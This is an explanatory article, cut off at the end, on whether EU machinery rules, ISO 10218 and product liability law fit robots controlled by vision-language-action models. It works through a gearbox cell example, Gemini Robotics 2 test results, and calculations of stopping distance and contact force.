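# Can robot safety standards and product liability law handle robots run by general-purpose AI models?

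## How robots are certified and how injury claims work

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or workpieces around a factory. It is strong, fast and often close to people, so two bodies of law deal with the harm it can do. Machinery safety law applies before the sale and requires the maker to work out how the machine could hurt someone, reduce the danger and take legal responsibility for the result. Product liability law applies after an injury, when a court decides whether the maker or another firm in the supply chain must pay. Both use technical standards, in which committees of engineers turn broad legal duties into measurements and tests.

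Most of these rules fit a particular kind of machine. Suppose a robot arm repeatedly stacks gearbox housings from a conveyor onto a pallet, behind a fence with one opening. A row of infrared beams, called a light curtain, covers the opening, and the arm stops when a worker breaks a beam. One firm made the arm, and another, the integrator, bought it and added the gripper, fence and program. The integrator is responsible for the safety of the whole installation, which a gearbox factory operates.

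### From a program to a prompt

The arm's program is a list of positions and conditions. When a sensor detects a housing, the gripper goes to one stored point, closes, and goes to another. An engineer can read the program and list every place the arm will go. Larger installations add cameras and planning software, but engineers still design perception, planning and control as separate modules. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) points out that this separation makes a system easier to interpret and control, but that a new task takes a lot of engineering.

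A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces those modules with one trained network. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, the prompt, and puts out robot movements. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as a function, which in slightly simplified form is

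π(A | I, ℓ, q)

Here I stands for the current camera images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and A for the next short run of movements. After the robot carries out that run, the cameras take new pictures and the model computes again. The widely used model π0 does this about twice a second, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), while the instruction stays the same for the whole task.

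Some of these models treat movement as language. OpenVLA, the open model that Hochedel and Lalonde tried on a real arm, divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and adds each step to its language model's vocabulary, so the next "word" it produces may be a small shift of the gripper to the left. One model can also control different kinds of robots. Developers trained π0 on single arms, pairs of arms and arms on moving bases, and the commercial model Gemini Robotics 2 controls three different embodiments, or robot bodies. A general-purpose model controller is a pretrained model that decides what a robot does across many tasks and is steered by prompts.

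The behavior of π depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights. When a user types a new instruction, ℓ changes and so do the robot's movements, but the checkpoint and all the software around it stay the same.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, measured how wording alone affects a robot model's performance. They had a fixed checkpoint of π0.5, a successor to π0, operate a simulated stove in 50 different layouts. It succeeded in all 50 when told to "switch on the stove" but in only one when told to "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings without correcting for the number of comparisons and expected about 21 pairs to look significant by chance, but chance does not explain a drop from 50 successes to one. In another test, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised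 the success rate by 44 percentage points. Because only the wording changed, an engineer who compared the software before and after would find no difference.

### The certification sequence

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs the gearbox arm. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027 and requires much the same sequence of steps. The manufacturer of the finished machine, in this case the integrator, must carry them out.

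Under ISO 12100, a 2010 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the integrator first sets the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, which is use that follows the instructions supplied with it. For the gearbox arm, this fits in one sentence: it stacks housings of a given weight on a pallet of a given size. The limits must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning departures from the instructions that follow from predictable human behaviour. For example, it is foreseeable that a worker will lean over the fence to straighten a crooked housing because stopping the line takes ten minutes, but probably not that a worker will ride on the gripper. The integrator also sets limits of space, such as how far the arm reaches, and limits of time. Comments on the draft of the standard's successor, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), closed on 14 September,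 and a draft of the new edition from ISO keeps the space and time limits.

The integrator next lists the hazards. The arm could crush someone against the pallet, or drop a housing on a foot. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how severe and how likely the injury is, then decides whether the risk must be reduced. If so, the law sets the order of remedies. Design comes first, so the integrator should consider a slower arm or a layout with no gap where someone could be crushed. Safeguards such as the fence and the light curtain come second, for dangers that design cannot remove. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last, for the risk that remains, so a "keep out" sign cannot replace a fence. The integrator then repeats the assessment, because a new fence can create a new place to trap a hand.

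A light curtain can't protect anyone if its wiring fails, so engineers also have to decide how reliable it must be. Stopping the arm when someone breaks a beam is a safety function, meaning a function intended to reduce a risk. The task controller determines how the robot does its work, such as which housing to lift next. ISO 13849-1 grades only safety functions, giving each a performance level (PL) from a to e based on how rarely it may fail dangerously. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports an international survey in which 90% of 715 respondents used this standard.

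The grade a function needs depends on whether the injury would heal, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether that person could get out of the way. At the gearbox cell, the injury could be permanent and the arm moves too fast to dodge, but workers go in only to clear the occasional jam, so the function needs PL d. A function at PL d has a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the higher of those rates, a light curtain that runs round the clock would fail dangerously about once in 114 years, and ten thousand of them would have about 88 dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure means that the arm would keep moving if somebody walked in, not that an accident has happened.

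Engineers reach a grade by using long-lived components, self-tests, duplicate channels, and precautions against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both channels. The hourly figure describes random hardware failures. Failure rates don't capture software mistakes well, so the standard sets rules for developing and checking the software.

None of this measures how well the task controller works. Kadam and Parsa list a version of OpenVLA that completes 97.1% of the tasks in LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark, so it fails about three in a hundred. That rate and the one-in-a-million figure measure different things, and most failed tasks hurt nobody. Still, the gap helps show why *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) rules out a VLA model as an industrial robot's only controller and calls for certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops around it.

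The last technical step is validation. The integrator calculates whether the stop function reaches PL d, then tests it in the finished cell, for instance by interrupting a light beam while the arm moves at full speed with a full load and measuring how far the arm travels before it stops. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, also requires the maker of the bare arm to verify and validate all design elements.

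### Who signs and who checks

Standards are voluntary, but in Europe some of them carry legal weight. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those, and anyone who disagrees must show otherwise. For example, following the European version of ISO 13849-1 for the light curtain helps the integrator show that the stop function is reliable, but not that the pallet is stable.

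For most machinery, nobody outside the company checks the result. The European Union lists riskier categories, and a manufacturer whose machine is not on the list does the assessment itself. The gearbox cell is not on the list, but the light curtain is, because it detects people. The firm that sells the light curtain may certify it itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation with authority to assess such products. A notified body is compulsory for a shorter list of products, which includes vehicle lifts and certain safety components that use machine learning.

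The integrator then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and puts the CE mark on the machine. The mark on the gearbox cell is the integrator's own statement that the cell complies. If a notified body took part, its number usually follows the mark. The integrator must keep the technical file for at least ten years and hand over source code if an authority needs it to check the machine.

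ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm with no gripper and no task cannot yet perform a specific job. The robot maker therefore signs a declaration of incorporation and provides assembly instructions, and the integrator is responsible for the complete installation.

### When someone gets hurt

Now suppose that the arm breaks a worker's wrist as she frees a jammed housing.

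A negligence claim is about a firm's conduct. The injured person must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful firm would have done, and that this caused her injury. She has a good case if the integrator mounted the light curtain too close for the arm to stop in time, and a competent integrator would have measured the stopping distance. If the integrator measured everything correctly and a relay in good condition failed anyway, she probably has no negligence case against it.

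Under strict liability, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every precaution. The worker still has to prove that the product was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm, so her claim fails if the robot hurt her without being defective. The usual justification for strict liability is that the maker can prevent defects, or insure against them and spread the cost, far more easily than the injured person can. American courts sort defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. EU law applies a single test, whether the product is as safe as people have a right to expect, but the same distinctions are useful there.

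A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design. For example, a robot arm might be built with the wrong brake spring, so that it coasts after a stop command while other arms of the same model stop immediately. This is usually the simplest kind of defect to prove, because the injured person can compare the brake with the design drawings.

A design defect makes every unit unsafe, even when it is built exactly as its maker intended. For example, the gearbox arm might restart by itself as soon as the curtain's beams are clear, even if the worker has stepped through them and is standing by the pallet. In many American states, she would argue that a reasonable alternative design, such as a reset button outside the fence, would have prevented the injury at modest cost.

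A product has a warning defect when its maker fails to tell people about a danger. For example, if the manual doesn't say that the gripper releases its load when the air supply drops, even a careful worker has no way of knowing. Courts are generally reluctant to let a warning excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed, and the safety rules likewise put design changes before warnings.

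A court can find for the worker on any of these claims even if the robot has a CE mark. Compliance with a standard is evidence of care or sound design, and often strong evidence, but it is not conclusive. The certification file can also help the worker, because it records what the integrator thought the machine was for, which hazards the integrator identified and how it chose to address them.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that highly autonomous robots need new frameworks for accountability and liability. They give the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. Such a robot looks defective on any of the usual tests, so the example alone does little to support their argument. The patient would have more difficulty showing which part of the system was defective and who made that part.

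### What the rules take for granted

The risk assessment depends on a stated task. The gearbox arm has a finite list of hazards because its job is limited. If a robot accepts any request, its intended use is either a very long list of tasks or a phrase like "household chores", and an engineer can't tell from either where the list of hazards ends. Some of those hazards also have nothing to do with force or speed. A robot can be slow, gentle and accurate while handing a knife to a child. This is a semantic hazard, one that depends on what the objects and the instruction mean.

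Validation assumes that engineers can specify a robot's behaviour and then test it. A hundred good cycles of the gearbox arm are decent evidence about the next one, but the same inference is weaker for VLA models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models on standard simulated tasks and found average success rates within 1.58 percentage points of one another. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, the gap grew to 31.08 points. (For the three models whose results they consider strictly comparable, it grew from 1.36 to 23.10.) Kadam and Parsa report tests in which two models with scores above 90% fell to zero when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. Watts and Cui cite work showing the opposite failure, in which nonsense instructions left performance intact because the model repeated a memorised movement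 whatever the words were. These results all come from simulation and count failed tasks, not injuries, but they make a pass on a fixed list of tests much harder to interpret.

A declaration of conformity also describes a particular configuration, and the gearbox cell keeps its configuration until somebody deliberately changes it. It is less obvious what has to stay fixed when a learned model runs the robot. Hochedel and Lalonde tested OpenVLA and its successor on a UR5e, a common industrial arm, and found that the arm moved unstably despite promising offline results. They traced much of the instability to factors outside the model's design, including coordinate conventions, timing, image processing and the training data. Freezing the model's weights therefore does not keep the configuration fixed if somebody can still move a camera or rewrite a prompt.

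A claimant also has to identify the maker. The European Union requires the manufacturer's name and address on the machine or, failing that, on its packaging or papers. For ten years, every firm in the supply chain must be able to tell the authorities who supplied it and whom it supplied. For the gearbox cell, that chain runs from the factory back to the integrator, and then to the firms that made the arm and the light curtain. It can be much longer, as in the experiments by Watts and Cui. Their π0 checkpoint came from earlier researchers, who had fine-tuned a model that others had built. Anthropic's model Claude wrote rules for rephrasing instructions, and a further model applied those rules to each request before the robot moved, so if a robot like that broke someone's wrist, it would have been acting on words its user had not typed.

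## One model, three robot bodies: Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind's robot system, Gemini Robotics 2, uses a similar chain of models. One model plans the job and writes short instructions, and a second turns each instruction into movement. Parada (2026) announced the system on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The release is a good test of the rules because DeepMind ran a single checkpoint on three robot bodies and published how often it succeeded at each task. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, looked for comparable figures from four other robot developers, including Tesla and Figure, and found that none had published absolute success rates.

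DeepMind went from the first version to version 2 in under a year and a half. It trained the first version, released in March 2025, mainly on a two-armed research robot called ALOHA 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Developers could then specialise it for more complex bodies such as Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that version 1.5 could do tasks on Apollo that it had been trained on only with ALOHA 2. Version 2 also moves a humanoid's legs, whereas the earlier versions moved only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its successor on 10 November 2026, 103 days after version 2 was released, so the July results are from an older model.

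### Three models with different jobs

The planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning). DeepMind built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to its model card, a short public document about a model's uses and limits (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). ER 2 takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out. A developer can list a navigation program or an entire VLA model as a tool. In an example from Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, "put the apple in the bowl" becomes separate steps for locating, grasping and placing.

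While the robot works, ER 2 monitors the video and determines when to start the next step. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it sorted video frames into five stages of a task with 57.4% accuracy, better than the other models they tested. It found key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second delay could scald someone when a robot is pouring hot coffee, though it would hardly matter when the robot is stacking gearbox housings.

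The VLA model that moves the robot is also called Gemini Robotics 2. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot's own computer, for places where the internet connection is slow or missing. ER 2 can pass movement tasks to any VLA model, so a robot maker could pair Google's planner with another company's controller. Any developer can use ER 2 over the internet, but DeepMind limits the two VLA models to early-access partners. TNW's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports more than 100 trusted testers.

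The planner's performance depends on what carries out its instructions. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 scored 60.0% when directing a real robot through a VLA model, 42.9% with a simulated robot through a VLA model, and 74.0% with a person operating a robot by remote control, according to charts that Utomo copied out. Utomo's explanation is that a person recovers from a bad grasp and fills in whatever the instruction left out. That seems plausible, given how badly π0.5 did when Watts and Cui told it to switch on the "hot plate" instead of the "stove". Google's documentation similarly advises developers using ER 2 to try a common synonym if a term isn't working.

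### One checkpoint on three bodies

DeepMind tested the main VLA model on an Apollo 2 humanoid with two different pairs of hands, and on a Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The more complex hand, the SharpaWave, has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The same checkpoint controlled all three combinations, as Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* also reports. These are DeepMind's success rates:

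| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
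| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The same robot with the same hands had both the highest and lowest rates. Utomo points out that screwing in a bulb requires keeping it aligned while turning it, whereas unscrewing one is much more forgiving. The five SharpaWave tasks average 49%, which would be a poor guide to the rate for either task.

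Neither Utomo nor Humanoid Guide gives the number of attempts. All five SharpaWave success rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 attempts per task, although 50 or 100 would also fit. If there were 25, the robot would have unscrewed the bulb 23 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 75% to 98%. DeepMind ran these tests itself, and Humanoid Guide notes that the release contains no independent results.

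Utomo concludes from the gripper's higher scores that more degrees of freedom made fine work worse. The table can't establish this because DeepMind reported no task on more than one body, and inserting a part with a gripper is a different job from sealing a bag with five fingers. A certifier would want to know whether a good result on the Franka helps predict performance on Apollo, and DeepMind would have to run the same task on both to find out.

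Success rates also leave out how the robot failed. A robot that fails to screw in a bulb might leave it on the table or break it next to somebody's hand, and a risk assessment needs to count those outcomes separately. A robot that finishes 92% of its tasks could be more dangerous than one that finishes 36%, if its failures include crushed fingers and the other robot usually just stops.

### Adapting the model to a new body

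Parada says On-Device 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. DeepMind showed it working on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots, which differ widely in shape, sensors and degrees of freedom.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the smaller model, gives success rates for two of the robots. As training time increased, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a small low-cost arm. The previous on-device model reached only 33.3% on the Dexmate and 6.7% on the SO101. The new model learns faster, but the SO101 still failed almost half the time after adaptation. The hours in the graphs are also per task, so a robot with dozens of jobs would probably need much more than a few hours of data.

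DeepMind moved the main VLA model from Apollo to the Franka without changing the checkpoint. Adapting On-Device 2 to a new robot does change the weights, so a company that does this ends up with a new checkpoint on a new body, and DeepMind may never have tested either. Whether that company then becomes a manufacturer depends on the law of modifications after sale. DeepMind's evaluation covered mainly standing two-armed robots, and its model card puts the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control out of scope.

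### Tests of refusing and stopping

A light curtain can't distinguish a knife from a spoon, so a robot that handles both needs some other protection against semantic hazards. DeepMind relies partly on the planner for this and introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, to test the planner. According to Parada, the benchmark measures the ability to refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and request human help when uncertain. For example, a planner should not instruct the VLA model to put a metal bowl in a microwave, and if it can't identify which of two bottles contains medicine, it should ask a person.

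DeepMind released the benchmark's data, but the launch post has no ASIMOV-Agentic scores. Utomo notes that DeepMind put them in a separate safety technical report. The launch charts do cover two other safety tests, one of following safety instructions and one of noticing people nearby:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
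| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6, which Utomo dates to April 2026, did worse on both tests than two general-purpose models not specialised for robots. ER 2 is a large improvement, and it also compares well with other models' results on an earlier benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke constraints on that benchmark at least 30% of the time when they had to consider a robot's physical limits, the physics and the camera images together. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress.

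Hansen and Xu also tried the stop on a humanoid. They report that ER 2 halted the robot when a person was nearby and automatically resumed work only once the area was clear. Automatic restart needs the same care here as at the gearbox cell, because the cameras may miss someone crouching behind a shelf.

Parada correctly describes stopping when people come close as a key requirement in collaborative safety standards, but those standards also set how reliable the stop must be. If a worker approached the robot once per shift and ER 2 missed 7% of approaches, the same share it missed on the benchmark, it would miss her about once every 14 shifts. The light curtain on the gearbox cell, at the minimum reliability for PL d, would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. This comparison is crude because benchmark cases may be harder than ordinary approaches, a working robot has more than one chance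 to detect a person, and the light curtain's figure covers only random hardware failures. But the gap is so large that none of these corrections is likely to close it.

The score also covers only part of the process of stopping the robot. Video has to reach Google's servers, ER 2 has to produce a tool call, and software on the robot has to act on it before the motors slow down. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second. At a normal walking speed of about 1.4 metres per second, a person could cross the one-metre zone between two images. If the connection drops, the tool call never arrives, so the robot needs another way to stop.

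More testing of the same kind would not get a planner to PL d. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for a single robot. To finish in the 103 days between versions 2 and 2.5, DeepMind would need about 1,200 robots running day and night, and it would then have to start again with the new version. Engineers don't need to test a light curtain for this long because they can calculate its reliability from data about its components and duplicate channels, but they have no comparable data for a model's weights.

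Certifiers can best use scores like these as evidence about semantic hazards, which performance levels don't measure. The scores can also expose a bad version, as they did with ER 1.6, and the task rates can help an integrator decide which jobs to exclude. Neither can give the probability of an injury in a particular kitchen or factory.

### Who has to keep people safe

Google's developer documentation tells developers that "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot". It also warns that generative models make mistakes and that robots can cause damage. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a Google DeepMind safety page from the time of version 1.5, says that DeepMind had not tested its models on every make of robot. It describes the feature that stops the robot near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

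The model card for ER 2 goes further and forbids users to employ the models for "safety-critical applications or work". The ban covers healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, that could exclude most work by a full-sized humanoid near people, since a malfunction that makes it fall over could easily injure someone. But *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's product page, calls the system's response to everyday commands ideal for instructing robots in "volatile, hazardous environments". An integrator who has to list foreseeable misuse under ISO 12100 could reasonably start with the uses that DeepMind advertises but its model card forbids.

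DeepMind's technical advice is more helpful. In the On-Device 2 card, it recommends three layers around the VLA model: an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, conventional controllers for avoiding collisions and managing balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Robot makers and integrators are familiar with the last two. The first is harder to provide where On-Device 2 is meant to be used, because Google offers its embodied reasoning model, ER 2, only over the internet. A robot in a basement with no signal could still move, but unless the developer supplied a substitute, it would lack the planner that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests.

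All of these statements concern the relationship between Google and the companies that use its models. A visitor knocked over by the robot has not agreed to any of them, and how much they count against her claim depends on product liability law.

### The weights, the robot or the installation

Certifying the weights alone would not account for a robot's mass, reach or speed, though it would be the cheapest approach because one approval could cover every robot that uses the checkpoint. The same wrong movement might tip over a cup if an SO101 makes it but break someone's arm if Apollo 2 does. Even the planner, which never moves anything directly, scored from 42.9% to 74.0% depending on what carried out its instructions.

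A certificate for the checkpoint and the body together would account for mass and speed and match how DeepMind reported its results, but it would leave out the robot's surroundings. Picking things up from a shelf carries different risks in a warehouse aisle than above a child's bed, and the manufacturer doesn't know where the customer will use the robot.

*ARC* argues that safety should be assessed at the level of the individual site. It describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but not enough to certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do in a particular place. *ARC* proposes its own additional layers to fill that gap, so its claim that the gap exists isn't disinterested, but the argument is sound. It also fits the existing treatment of the gearbox cell, where the integrator is responsible for the complete installation.

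The integrator of the gearbox cell can measure every part of it and keep it unchanged. An integrator who uses ER 2 can measure how far the robot travels after a stop command, but can't inspect the weights on Google's servers or prevent Google from withdrawing the model. Google shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, about four months after its release, and told developers to upgrade by changing the model's name in their code. If an integrator had certified an installation with ER 1.6 in June, by September the robot would have had either no planner or one that the integrator had never tested there.

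## A factory arm run by a learned model under ISO 10218:2025

The gearbox factory can avoid that problem by running a model on its own computer and keeping a single checkpoint. Suppose it does so because its product range has grown, and the arm now has to move housings, shafts and boxes of fasteners in whatever order they arrive. Writing a program for each would take too long, so the integrator replaces the stored program with a VLA model, and a shift leader types in what needs moving. The factory also removes the fence so that workers can bring parts on foot, and a laser scanner near the floor measures how close they come to the arm.

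The main standard for this cell is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Neither of its two parts lists AI among its main changes. The standard still suits a learned controller fairly well, because many of its requirements limit what the arm can do, regardless of what controls it.

### The robot and the application

Part 1 is for the company that makes the arm, and Part 2 is for whoever turns it into a working installation. ISO (2025) rewrote Part 2 around the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm and its gripper. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that an application becomes a "robot cell" once it has safeguards that protect people. A scanner, a light curtain or the arm's own safety functions may be enough without a fence.

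The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for arms meant to work near people. ISO dropped it because engineers can only validate an application as collaborative, not a robot. The same arm may be harmless with a foam pad on its wrist and dangerous with a blade there. Part 2 now includes most of the detailed limits for working near people, which used to be in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. The method for calculating a safe distance is now in a mandatory annex, while the limits on contact are in an annex that only gives guidance.

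Nelson Shea, who is responsible for compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, compared with just a few in the 2011 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* describes a new division of arms into two classes. A Class I arm has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and its safety functions need only PL b. Every other arm is in Class II and needs PL d. The sensor maker SICK writes in a blog post, *More safety for humans and machines*, that Part 2, which covers the whole installation, sets the level for each safety function according to the risk, whereas the old edition often required PL d throughout. The gearbox arm is too heavy and fast for Class I, and the stop that protects workers would still need PL d.

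The United States has adopted both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in full as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which the trade association A3 (2025) published in September 2025. The American version has a third part for factories that use robot cells. American and Canadian experts wrote it because ISO standards do not address users, as Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports.

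### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The best argument that ISO 10218 can already handle learned controllers is that nobody has to trust them. The VLA model only requests movements. A separate safety controller, built into the arm, measures the actual speed and position and stops the motors if either goes past a limit. Similarly, a lorry's speed limiter works regardless of who is driving.

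Part 1 supplies most of the necessary safety functions. One monitors speed. Another restricts the arm to a defined space, so that it can't swing over the walkway whatever commands the model sends. A third limits stopping distance, and a fourth checks that a stopped arm stays still. These functions need PL d, but the model has no performance level because it is the task controller. As long as the limits hold, a model that fails three tasks in a hundred is only a production problem.

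The argument holds only if the model cannot change the limits and the integrator calculates with the worst movement the arm could make. Part 1 helps with the first condition by requiring checksums on safety settings and, where a cyber threat could affect safety, measures such as user authentication. For the second, an engineer may be able to show that an arm running a fixed program always moves away from the aisle while carrying a housing. A VLA model could reverse the arm at any moment, so the integrator should assume that it is moving toward the worker at the highest speed the safety controller allows, with the heaviest load it can carry.

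### The distance in one cell

ISO/TS 15066 describes a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm must always be able to stop before a person can reach it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the calculation. If we combine the measurement errors into one term, the required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

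The person moves at speed v_h during the system's reaction time, T_r, and the arm's stopping time, T_s. The arm travels at v_r until the brakes act, then moves a further distance, S_s, while stopping. C allows for the part of a body that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the arm.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, sets walking speed at 1.6 metres per second and the speed of a reaching hand at 2 metres per second. Suppose the gearbox cell takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot arm then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. From a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot brakes for 0.4 seconds and travels 0.2 metres while braking. The person walks 0.8 metres in the half second between entering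 the zone and the robot stopping. The integrator also allows 0.85 metres for a person's arm stretched out above the scanner's beam and 0.10 metres for measurement errors.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Person walks (m) | Robot travels before braking (m) | Robot travels while braking (m) | Allowances (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.53 |
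| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 2.0 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 3.39 |

Nothing in the table depends on whether a program or a model controls the arm. The table also shows how much distance is added when the model isn't trusted to move away from people. At 1 metre per second, the robot's own movement accounts for only 0.30 of the 2.05 metres, so an integrator who could prove that the arm always moves away from people would shorten the distance by 30 centimetres. At 2 metres per second, the reduction would be 1 metre.

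The assumptions about the person matter more, at least at moderate speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small, and calls the resulting distance conservative. At 1.6 metres per second, the distance the person covers before the robot stops would double, from 18 to 37 centimetres. A factory that used the lower speed would need good reason to assume nobody could hurry towards the arm.

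### When contact is allowed

A worker who has to hand parts to the arm can't stay two metres away. For this kind of work the standard offers power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch someone as long as the contact is gentle enough. The limit depends on the part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring and require that the energy of the collision not compress it past the permitted force. This gives

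v_max = F_max × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning how heavy each feels at the point of contact.

If the permitted force for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest's stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If it picks up a 10 kg housing and its effective mass rises to 20 kg, the limit falls to 0.48 metres per second. Unlike an arm programmed to always lift a known part, an arm run by a VLA model might pick up the wrong one. The integrator therefore has to set the speed for the heaviest object the gripper can lift, or weigh each object with a sensor reliable enough to count as part of the safety function.

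### What the arm is holding

The formulas include masses, speeds and stiffness, but no term for what kind of object the arm is holding. If somebody leaves an open box cutter on the conveyor and the model directs the arm to pick it up, the arm could still cut a worker while staying within the permitted speed and force. A Class I arm would be no safer, because 50 newtons is enough to cut someone with a sharp blade.

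Distance protects against some of these hazards. If the arm lets go of a shaft at a height of 1 metre while moving horizontally at 1 metre per second, the shaft lands about 45 centimetres away, well inside the two metres that separate the arm from the worker. But distance doesn't help when the harm comes later. The model might balance a box of fasteners on the edge of the pallet, or put a part straight from the furnace among the finished ones. When a worker walks up to collect the box or the part, every safety function works and the arm stops, but the box falls on her foot or the part burns her hand.

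ISO 10218 covers the objects a robot handles. Part 2 has requirements on gripper shape, temperature and hazardous substances, and its introduction contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues. But the integrator has to know in advance which kind of load the robot will carry. Part 2 also excludes some hazards, including those of processing materials and of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. An integrator whose arm might pick up a bottle of acid needs to apply other standards and assess that hazard separately.

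The integrator's best remedy is to make the robot less general. The integrator can install a feeder that delivers only listed parts, and have the shift leader choose from a menu of tested instructions instead of typing freely. A gripper shaped to fit housings can't easily hold a knife, which is better than a software check because it removes the hazard by design. With these measures, the cell again has a finite list of workpieces and tasks, so the integrator can assess it under Part 2. The model still saves a lot of programming and copes with parts that arrive at odd angles, but the factory can use it only for the listed tasks.

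### An unfenced cell with a soldering iron

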